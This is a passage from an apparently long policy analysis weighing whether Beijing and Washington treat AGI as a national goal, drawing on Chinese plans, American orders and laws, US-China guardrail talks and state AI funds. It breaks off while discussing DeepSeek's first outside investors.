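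*Tongyong rengong zhineng* appears once in the plan, in the phrase about mathematical models. One article, whose title denies that the plan set AGI as a goal, argues that the term is better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". That translation is probably right. But even if the term does mean AGI, the government did not make AGI its goal, because the plan lists it only once, among topics for mathematical research, and sets deadlines for other things.

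Johnson also relies on the State Council's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). He takes this second phrase as a sign that generalisable intelligence was a policy horizon from the start. In machine learning, however, generalisation means that a system performs well on data not used in its training. A face-recognition program that still works with a new camera generalises well. Engineers want this property even in the narrowest systems, so the phrase is about as likely to appear in a plan for surveillance cameras as in a plan for AGI.

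The Jamestown Foundation article is also inconsistent about the 2017 wording. Johnson quotes 通用人工智能 from the plan, but writes a few paragraphs later that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" that term by name. The quotation is correct, so the later statement is wrong. The mistake is small, but it makes the change Johnson describes, from AGI as an implicit aim to an explicit one, look larger.

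### The Politburo sentence and its explanation

In late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the 24-member Politburo promoted *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a meeting readout for the first time. Heide points out that the 2017 plan and the documents that followed it had rarely dealt with general systems, and sees the new texts as a shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were building.

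The readout has one sentence on the subject. The Politburo wanted officials to attach importance to the development of general AI, build an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. The same Chinese verb, *zhongshi* (重视), applies to both development and risk prevention, so if the sentence made AGI a national goal, it also made risk prevention one. The Politburo set no target or deadline and named no ministry to do the work.

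*People's Daily* later explained the term, and sceptics have relied on its explanation since. The newspaper said that specialised AI uses a particular set of algorithms to complete particular tasks, while general AI can combine text, images and speech and apply what it has learned to new tasks. Chan concludes that the leadership meant something like "general-purpose AI" rather than AGI as Americans understand it.

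The passage that Chan quotes contains evidence for both readings. The contrast with special-purpose systems supports Chan's. But the newspaper also writes that general AI is known as "strong AI" (强人工智能), draws inferences as a person does, and solves problems creatively. In English, "strong AI" commonly means a machine with human-level intelligence, though some philosophers reserve the term for a machine with a mind. The term and the comparison with people support the AGI reading.

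*Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that communicates the Party's economic policy, gave its own definition, which Heide cites: a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A user impressed by ChatGPT in 2023 might have thought it already met both newspapers' descriptions. The newspapers wrote these when even specialists disagreed about what large models could do, and the Politburo's members quite possibly had no settled view about which of the two things they were promoting.

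### Local measures

Beijing's city government acted quickly, releasing measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* and a plan for partnerships with industry on 23 May 2023. These documents are far more specific than the Politburo's sentence. Heide describes a partnership between Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. The partnership would pool and subsidise computing power and apparently give the city's large-model teams priority. The city called the need "urgent" and planned to draw on more capacity in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei.

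A second partnership, with nine founding members, would supply training data. The city would also support research on reasoning, AI agents, and alternative ways of developing general AI. It wanted research on aligning models with human intentions, and it wanted independent bodies to evaluate models.

The named partners and pooled resources suggest a serious government effort, but they don't show whether its goal is AGI. Chan observes that the terms "AI" and *tongyong rengong zhineng* are almost interchangeable in the measures, and that the support for computing, data and applications hardly differs from ordinary AI policy. I would expect the same support from a city that wanted AGI, since AGI companies also need chips and data, so the list is weak evidence either way.

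In the most suggestive clause, the city undertakes to explore "new paths" to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (探索通用人工智能新路径), through robots that learn by acting in the world and through systems modelled on the brain. City officials, or the scientists who advised them, therefore seem to have wanted something beyond the large models of the day. Scientists who might have given such advice already worked in the city, at the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

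Elsewhere the term looks more like a label for existing AI. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" application competition in Ulanqab, a city of data centres, and more than 120 companies took part. A few days later, Anhui Province helped host a national competition that drew over 300 teams. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some winners could collect subsidies worth millions if they set up their projects in the province. A competition for applications of AGI would have been premature in 2023 if AGI meant a machine that matches people, so the organisers evidently had existing models in mind. Anhui's subsidies are consistent with wanting to attract companies to the province.

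### Xi's remarks and the AI+ opinions

Xi spoke about AI again at a Politburo study session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's breakthrough. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change, and he asked for advances in basic theory and for hardware and software under Chinese control. Chan notes that he did not mention AGI.

Johnson nevertheless finds "a tacit endorsement of AGI" in the session, partly because Xi urged China to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". No word in the Chinese phrase, 占领先机、赢得优势, means "decisive". *Xianji* (先机) is the advantage of moving early, and a leader could use the same phrase about other technologies, such as electric cars. It is also hard to see why Xi would have endorsed AGI only tacitly if he wanted to endorse it. He was speaking to senior officials after a recent Chinese success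 in large models, and the Politburo had used a term for AGI two years before.

In August the State Council (2025) sent its opinions on the AI+ initiative to every province and ministry. They set measurable targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, which should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

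The opinions omit AGI, but they support research along various technical paths, which could help people trying to build it. Their numerical targets, however, measure how widely people and organisations use AI. China could meet them with models no better than those of 2025, or miss them even after building AGI if the new system stayed in a laboratory.

Local governments have copied these targets. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (Chongqing Municipal People's Government, 2026) repeats the target of more than 90 per cent by 2030 and adds one of its own, a core AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan. This gives Chongqing officials who want to please Beijing a reason to put agents into offices and factories.

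Chan compares AI+ with the Internet+ initiative of 2015, which encouraged industries and public services to adopt the internet. Chan argues that nobody "won" the internet, and Beijing seems to see AI similarly, as a powerful general technology whose benefits depend on how well a country uses it. The comparison fits the AI+ opinions well and the Five-Year Plan a little less well. Chan was writing in February 2026, a month before the plan came out.

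### "Explore" in the Five-Year Plan

The term enters the plan in a section on AI models, where the drafters undertook to encourage innovation in agents, embodied intelligence and other technologies, and to "explore development paths for general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). EUCLERA translates this as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese has no word for "actively". The drafters did write "actively explore" (积极探索) in the following chapter, about using digital technology to improve local health care and make education fairer, but the English version omits "actively" there.

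"Explore" is one of the plan's weaker verbs. The plan also uses it for introducing spring and autumn school holidays, extending compulsory education and measuring the carbon that the sea absorbs. For more definite goals, it gives figures, such as mechanising more than 80 per cent of ploughing, sowing and harvesting, and having about 86 per cent of coastal waters be of good quality. The section on AI models gives no figure or date for general AI and names no responsible ministry. The same section uses a stronger verb, "accelerate", for research into more efficient ways of training and running models.

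The DigiChina forum contains two translations of the same phrase. Triolo writes that the plan is to "explore" the development of artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, a writer on China who co-edited the forum, translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts this with American definitions, which typically emphasise human-like intelligence.

The plan's next sentence supports Costigan's reading. It promotes "general" large models (通用大模型) together with models for particular industries, and there *tongyong* can only mean "general-purpose". But the sentence also counts against that reading, because China already had general-purpose models in 2026, and the plan would hardly propose exploring a path to something it promotes in the next sentence. So the earlier term probably refers to a more capable kind of AI that did not yet exist, although the plan does not specify how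 capable it would have to be.

Costigan's conclusion holds despite this objection because it doesn't really depend on the translation. Costigan thinks Beijing has accepted AGI as a worthwhile research subject without staking the country's future on it, and takes the word "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term aim. The verb, the lack of a target and the phrase's position at the end of a list are all consistent with that view.

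Other parts of the plan have a more competitive tone. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 references to AI, compared with six in the previous plan, and picks out military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions". These show how much AI in general has risen in importance. The chapter on AI+ writes specifically about a contest in AI, and calls for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). "Seize the commanding heights" could easily sound like a race to AGI if quoted without the rest of the phrase.

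The plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach when they work on national research tasks. This is well short of direction on the five-level scale of involvement. Charles Sun of Yale similarly argues in the DigiChina forum that the state is using subsidies and purchasing rules to make some choices cheaper for firms, rather than telling them to build specific models.

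LexisNexis' *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline* reports that three of the twenty targets concern innovation. One is for total research and development spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, the same as in the previous plan. Some of that money may go to AGI research, but the target does not require it.

### The work report of 2026

The premier's work report, published in the same month as the plan, does not mention AGI. According to a summary in China Electronics News (2026), it says officials should expand AI+, speed up the spread of smart devices and agents, and promote commercial use of AI at scale in important industries.

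Costigan infers that AGI matters enough for a five-year plan but is not pressing enough for a one-year plan. This inference is fair, and it is evidence that the government is not rushing to reach AGI. A government that expected AGI within two or three years and wanted to get there first would probably have given its ministries work on it for 2026. The omission is much weaker evidence against a long-term pursuit of AGI. If Chinese leaders hoped to reach AGI in the 2040s, they could leave it out of the annual report every year until then.

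### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

China's national policy documents show a less steady course since 2017 than Johnson (2025) describes. Johnson argues that AGI has "steadily moved from implicit objective to explicit policy goal" over that period.

| Date | Text | Use of *tongyong rengong zhineng* | What officials had to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | Once, as a research topic | An AI industry of a set size by 2020, 2025 and 2030 |
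| April 2023 | Politburo readout | "Attach importance to" its development | Nothing specific |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | None | Nothing specific |
| August 2025 | AI+ opinions | None | Adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| March 2026 | Government work report | None | Wider commercial use of AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "Explore" paths to it | Nothing specific |

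In the national documents with definite targets, the targets are for the size of the AI industry or the use of AI. When the leadership has used the term AGI, it has asked for attention or exploration. This pattern fits Explanation B, in which the leadership wants broad AI strength and welcomes AGI as a possible bonus.

Johnson regards frontier research and diffusion as one strategy, so he counts the AI+ targets as "AGI-linked". He also treats an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 as proof that AGI had entered industrial planning, although the phrase he quotes from it refers to general and industry-specific large models. Almost any AI policy would count as evidence under this method. Johnson could have cited a mention of AGI in the State Council's AI+ opinions as support, but they don't mention it, and he cites the agents and adoption targets instead. Because he could read the opinions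 as support either way, they are weak evidence for his case.

The article's forecast is a fairer test. Johnson expected more prescriptive targets in the short run for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. Five months later, the Five-Year Plan's section on models included a system for evaluating what models can do, but no capability target. Chongqing's adoption target fits the forecast about agents. A national capability target would have been the strongest evidence of the three that the government was pursuing AGI, because a government that only wanted its factories to use AI would have less need for one.

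The sceptics did not foresee everything either. Johnson said in 2025 that Beijing took AGI seriously as a long-term aim, and a few months later the country's main planning document included a line on it. That line favours Johnson's view over the view that Chinese leaders have no interest in AGI. It does less to distinguish Johnson's view from Costigan's, since both can explain why a government would want researchers to explore AGI.

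### Warnings about advanced AI

In February 2026 Chan found that official statements in China generally gave no sense that AGI might be close. Some of the most striking official language later that year concerned the dangers of AI. In September the minister of state security published an essay on its risks, and in November *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, carried an article on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that self-improving AI might advance faster and faster. These two texts suggest that very advanced AI had become a respectable subject in official circles.

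A warning about an intelligence explosion suggests that its author thinks one could happen, or at least wants readers to think so. This weakens one argument against an AGI goal, that Chinese officials don't take the possibility seriously enough to pursue it. But people who take it seriously may want to prevent it, to make sure that nobody else gets there first, or to have it for themselves once it is safe. A government might publish such a warning under any of the three explanations.

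The State Council has combined ambition with caution before. In its 2017 plan, it set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation, but also warned that AI could disrupt employment, privacy and international relations, and insisted on "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. The 2026 Five-Year Plan includes a system for managing AI risks, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a few pages after the line about exploring general AI.

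An essay on AI by the minister of state security, whose job is to look for threats, is weaker evidence of the country's research goals than one by the science minister would be. A *Qiushi* article also ranks below a State Council document and does not commit any ministry to act.

Warnings could become better evidence if officials made sacrifices to act on them. If Beijing made its leading labs stop training models above a certain capability, it would give up progress towards AGI, which a government set on reaching it soon would be reluctant to do. If it responded to the same fears by moving those labs' best researchers and chips into a state project, the warnings would look more like preparation for a race.

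## American policy documents

American policy texts also vary in how far they bind officials. Acts of Congress bind them most firmly. A president can instruct agencies through executive orders and national security memoranda, but must fund the work with money Congress has granted, and the next president can cancel the instructions. Trump scrapped Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A strategy such as the AI Action Plan recommends actions that agencies then take under their existing powers and budgets. Advisory commissions can only make suggestions, and officials' remarks bind nobody, though a president can turn a remark into an order within days.

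The best evidence that a government is pursuing AGI would be a law or order that names AGI, sets a target for reaching it, makes an office responsible and provides funding. None of the main American policy documents from October 2024 to December 2026 meets all four conditions.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory panel, came closest to asking for such a law. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

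The commission used "AGI" to mean systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. Many people would call a system that met the second condition superintelligence.

The commissioners expected companies to do much of the work. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre firms, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating. Under this plan, the government would have been commissioning AGI, and commissioning is high enough on the five-level scale to make AGI a policy goal.

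But the commission has no power to start a programme. The Washington Times (2024) accurately described it as a "congressionally chartered panel" urging the government to act. The recommendation shows that some of the people Congress appointed to study China wanted a state AGI project. The later actions of Congress and the president are better evidence of the government's own aims.

### Biden's memorandum and Trump's Action Plan

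President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Its first objective was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The memorandum concerns "frontier AI models", which it defines as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. That standard rises as the technology improves, so the memorandum doesn't specify a level of ability that American models should reach.

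Biden's memorandum gave agencies specific tasks. The government's AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Biden also told agencies to help AI experts immigrate and to protect American labs from spies. The memorandum contained no order to build AGI. Still, a government that always wants its companies at the frontier will eventually want them to have AGI, if AGI is possible and other countries keep advancing. The memorandum is therefore better evidence of interest in AGI than a plan to spread existing AI would be.

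Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the race for global dominance that worried people at the Shanghai conference. It says the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chipmakers, cloud companies, software developers and customers abroad. A country could have the largest one without having AGI, and the plan sets no target for reaching AGI.

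In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa finds the two countries' plans surprisingly similar. Both governments want to speed up AI development and diffusion, and both favour open-source models. The American plan's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is at least as competitive as anything in the Chinese one. He sees the main difference in the role of the state. Beijing wants to supply chips, computing networks and data, while Washington concentrates on removing what it regards as barriers.

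The White House's 2026 fact sheet likewise described the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership. Removing regulations helps companies that want to sell chatbots to insurers as much as it helps companies that want AGI. On the five-level scale, it counts as permission and encouragement. This is only weak evidence that the government lacks an AGI goal, since American investors are already paying for the research.

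### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's report, Trump ordered the creation of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. The department must build what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls a "closed-loop" platform, in which AI systems propose experiments, automated laboratories carry them out, and the results guide the next round.

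The order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific and technical challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them. It therefore gives officials far more definite duties than China's instruction to "explore" paths to general AI does. But it does not require them to build AGI, and the work depends on money from Congress.

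The Genesis Mission is fairly strong evidence that Trump did not want a state AGI project in late 2025. He already had national laboratories, supercomputers and a commission's proposal for a crash programme, and he assigned the laboratories and computers to science. Supporters of Explanation A, that the state is pursuing AGI itself, could argue that automated research is a step towards AGI. It could still be one, because AI agents that can plan experiments in chemistry might also help to plan experiments in AI. The mission is much weaker evidence about whether Trump wanted companies to build AGI.

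### A committee on AGI

Congress wrote AGI into law in December 2025, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Section 1535 required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

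An earlier Senate bill called the committee the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, the bill named the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs and included the vice chiefs of the armed services as members. The seniority of its members suggests that lawmakers took AGI seriously.

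The committee's task is to study AGI and prepare for it. In a legal commentary on the act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold write that senior officials will use the committee to decide how the Pentagon should evaluate and govern advanced AI and AGI and reduce the risks. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, the members will also forecast AI progress and assess what adversaries are doing.

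The Pentagon would need to study AGI whether it hoped to build it, expected American companies to build it or feared that China would. The section that sets up the committee is therefore good evidence that Congress thinks AGI might arrive, but poor evidence that it wants the government to bring it about. The committee's report could be more informative, especially if it recommends a programme and Congress funds it.

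| Date | Text | Does it name AGI? | Who has to do what | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Biden's memorandum | No, "frontier AI models" | Several agencies: test models, protect labs, attract experts | None of its own |
| November 2024 | Commission's report | Yes, as something to acquire | Nobody, unless Congress agrees | A request to Congress |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | No | Many agencies: remove barriers, support building and exports | None of its own |
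| November 2025 | Genesis Mission order | No | Department of Energy: build an AI platform for science | Depends on Congress |
| December 2025 | Defence act, section 1535 | Yes, as something to prepare for | Pentagon committee: report by January 2027 | None for building AGI |

### Preparing, winning and building

Several of these documents are about beating China, which is a different goal from preparing for AGI or building it. A country can stay ahead by improving its own AI or by holding its rival back. If Chinese progress stopped tomorrow, the United States could keep its lead with the models it already has, but a government that wanted AGI would still need more capable ones.

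The two aims do coincide if leaders believe that AGI will settle the contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine". Under this doctrine, AI first becomes good enough to do AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that no rival can match. Finally, it can easily disarm its rivals or force them to stop their own AI programmes. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can keep control of its AI throughout.

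The Biden officials who wanted to withhold chips from China held a version of this belief, but the administration also worried about losing control of AI. In 2024 it sent a large delegation to Switzerland for talks with China. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

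The Trump administration has been less consistent. Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has sounded like a believer. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his view of the main danger in June 2026. In September he said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A week later he told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model was a step towards AGI.

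Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter fits the dominance doctrine well, but his advice to Congress does not. He wanted American developers to release more open-source models, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026), and Chinese companies could download those models as easily as anyone else. Someone who thought a small lead in AI would decide the future of the world would probably want to keep the best models secret. Bessent may expect the most powerful models to stay closed, or he may see the race mainly as a contest for customers. Either way, his comment about Mythos concerned a company's progress and did not commit the government to anything.

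Trump has mostly talked about the lead itself. He told reporters in Ireland in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), but did not say what winning would mean. An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation argues that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way AI company chiefs do. The Action Plan's emphasis on an ecosystem supports that view of the White House, but Bessent's strongest remarks count against it.

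### When AI became "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The new wording would mislead anyone who searched American documents for signs of an AGI goal.

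The order applies the term to anything federal law already defines as AI, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition includes spam filters. Dickey's legal analysis, *AI by any other name?*, concludes that the immediate change is to the wording and leaves the law as it was. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition to Congress.

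According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump introduced the term at the United Nations a week earlier, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers, rather than technical experts, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the former.

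The name "Super Intelligence" now covers ordinary research. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy announced Genesis Mission awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". One of the twelve projects is called AI-extended Interfacial Separations. *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) describes the force, which Trump announced in early October, as a four-member group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that coordinates Washington's AI work. Its name could be misread as meaning that it builds superintelligence. Trump said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026).

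The White House justified the name partly by the growing abilities of frontier systems, which it said increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". Similarly, the Chinese trade newspaper said in 2024 that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. If an official thinks superintelligence has more or less arrived, their use of the word is not evidence that the government is trying to reach it.

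Because of the rebranding, "superintelligence" in the name of the US-China dialogue may mean no more than "AI", and the name is not evidence that either government expects machines far beyond human ability. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Congress may keep the older meaning. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would use the term only for a frontier model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it.

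### Testing models before release

The administration denounced rules on the release of AI models for more than a year, then began to consider some in spring 2026. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) explains that it did so because new models had become exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The administration issued an order on advanced AI in June, the same month it put controls on Anthropic's models. The opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes the country's lead to its AI industry and to the government's refusal to burden it with regulation, then adds that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations". heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the order provides for early government access to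 new models. The order also creates a clearing house in which the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA work with companies that volunteer to find and fix software flaws.

The August testing framework is also voluntary. Companies may submit closed models for government review before release, but the White House does not plan to publish the terms, and open models are exempt from restrictions once their developers release them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes a source saying that companies would take part to stay in the government's "good graces". Kyle Chan told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed American labs more than competition from Chinese models. If he is right, beating China is not always the administration's first concern.

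Neither measure directs companies to build more capable models or stops them from doing so. Reviews before release are about equally likely under all three explanations, since a government might want to see new models early whether it wanted AGI or only wanted to protect its banks from hackers. The reviews do show that Washington can learn more about frontier labs without taking control of their goals.

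### Trump and Xi on guardrails

Trump's statements about limits on AI changed between September and November. On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". When the visit ended, he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to the "hoax" of global warming. He also rejected working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Yet the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

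In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected that the two sides would next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' views differed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Washington tightened its limits on advanced chip exports just before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump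 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The next day Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". Bessent gave one example, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The researcher jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. Trump also said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". On 4 December he repeated the thought and added that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

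This is a real change of tone, but neither government has given up much. Keeping an officer in charge of an army's weapons does not limit the size of the models a country's labs can train. Trump can consistently favour a bilateral deal and oppose global rules, since he would have a veto over the deal. The chip limits are probably a bigger sacrifice for Washington than the guardrails were, because American companies lose sales, but they are meant to slow China's progress, not America's.

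### Can a government limit AGI and still want it?

Some members of Congress want much stronger measures. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in early December and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The proposed FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI acts would let the government block or slow frontier models. So far these proposals represent only their sponsors' views, and the president has usually argued for the opposite.

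If Congress required labs to pass safety tests before releasing a model, the government could still have AGI as a goal, provided that officials intended to approve models that passed. Governments license nuclear power stations and sometimes refuse permission, even when they want more nuclear power. Such a law could even suit a government that wanted AGI for itself, if officials could use a model that the public could not.

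Limits on training are harder to reconcile with the goal of building AGI, because they delay the research. A government with that goal might accept a delay of a year or two to make AGI safer, but it would have trouble explaining a permanent limit on capability. A ban on superintelligence would contradict the commission's proposal for machines that outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

Washington's response to a ceiling on AI that applied to both countries would help show whether it wants AGI or wants to beat China. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would have reason to accept the ceiling, since it would preserve the current ranking. A government set on AGI would refuse it, even if it could check that China was complying. Bessent came close to the first kind of reasoning in May 2026, when he said that China would not be discussing AI with the United States if China were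 in the lead. Lawder reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent expected Washington to write its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

In September, Trump refused to slow AI development, which is consistent with a goal of building AGI. But nobody had offered him a limit he could verify, and he gave the American lead as his reason, so he might have refused only because he expected China to use a pause to catch up.

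## Public money

Spending is stronger evidence of a government's intentions than a speech, but it is easy to misread. Headlines usually give only the total, while the records of a grant, loan or share purchase can show who paid, what the money was for, what the recipient promised in return and how much control the payer gained.

### Reading the records

Governments announce the size of a fund before they supply the money, sometimes long before. The Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund in 2017 with a planned size of 100 billion yuan. It has received only 30.1 billion, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a trade blog's comparison of three national funds. The fund's managers then have to choose companies and pay them. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, likewise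 treats an official announcement as evidence that an institution has a mandate, and looks elsewhere for evidence of what the institution has done.

Chinese state funds also invest in one another, so adding up their announced sizes counts some money twice. When Wuhan launched a 1-billion-yuan AI fund in June 2026, one of its three investors was a provincial fund for humanoid robots, as 姚 reports in *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (2026).

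Much of the money comes from local governments. In February 2025, Beijing's city government announced a 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics, larger than the national AI fund. In October 2026, state investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee founded, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). As with the city fund in the worked example, such investments are weak evidence about the national leadership.

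A grant pays for agreed work and does not have to be repaid. A fund that buys shares owns part of the company, which decides what work to do, and the fund aims to sell the shares at a profit. A government can use the same money for either purpose, as the US government did in August 2025 when it converted subsidies already promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent.

The purpose of the money is usually hardest to establish, because few budgets have a line for AGI research. Subsidies for chip factories and for hospitals that use AI may help an AGI lab, but only indirectly. Even when a state fund buys shares in a lab, the lab can spend the money on researchers or chips, or leave it in the bank.

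### The chip fund and the AI fund

Two Chinese funds matter most here, and journalists have confused them. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (nicknamed the "Big Fund") has financed Chinese chipmakers since 2014. Its third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion) in capital from 19 state shareholders, including the finance ministry and six large state banks. The National AI Industry Investment Fund began in January 2025, has 60.06 billion yuan (about $9 billion) and may invest only in AI.

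The AI fund gets nearly all its capital from the chip fund. *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the chip fund's third phase put up 60 billion yuan as the AI fund's only limited partner, an investor that supplies money but doesn't manage the fund. A separate company, Guozhi Investment, manages it. The two funds' combined capital is about 344 billion yuan, not 404 billion, because adding their sizes would count the 60 billion twice.

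Zhang Jianhua, an official in the industry ministry's planning department, introduced the AI fund in April 2025. Zhang said it would "invest early, invest small" in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and would watch how quickly companies could bring robots to market. Guozhi Investment could back an AGI lab under this mandate, but Zhang described a fund for the whole AI industry.

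The fund's investments have been just as broad. 战投观察 traced about 16 of them through company registrations and press reports. They include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, but also a cybersecurity company, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and two robot makers. According to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), the fund also paid 1.4 billion yuan for 1.14 per cent of Kling AI, which makes a video generator. That is more than it paid for its first stake in DeepSeek.

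After 21 months the publicly known payments came to about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9 per cent of the fund. The true figure may be higher, because the fund has never published a list of its investments. 战投观察 calls the fund the slowest of the three, but 21 months is only 13 per cent of its 13-year term. The pace is more consistent with Zhang's description of the fund as "patient capital" than with a race.

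### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek is the best test case because it pursued AGI for almost three years without outside money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded, was its only funder until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. By then one of DeepSeek's models had shaken American technology stocks, and the company had launched that model's successor, V4.

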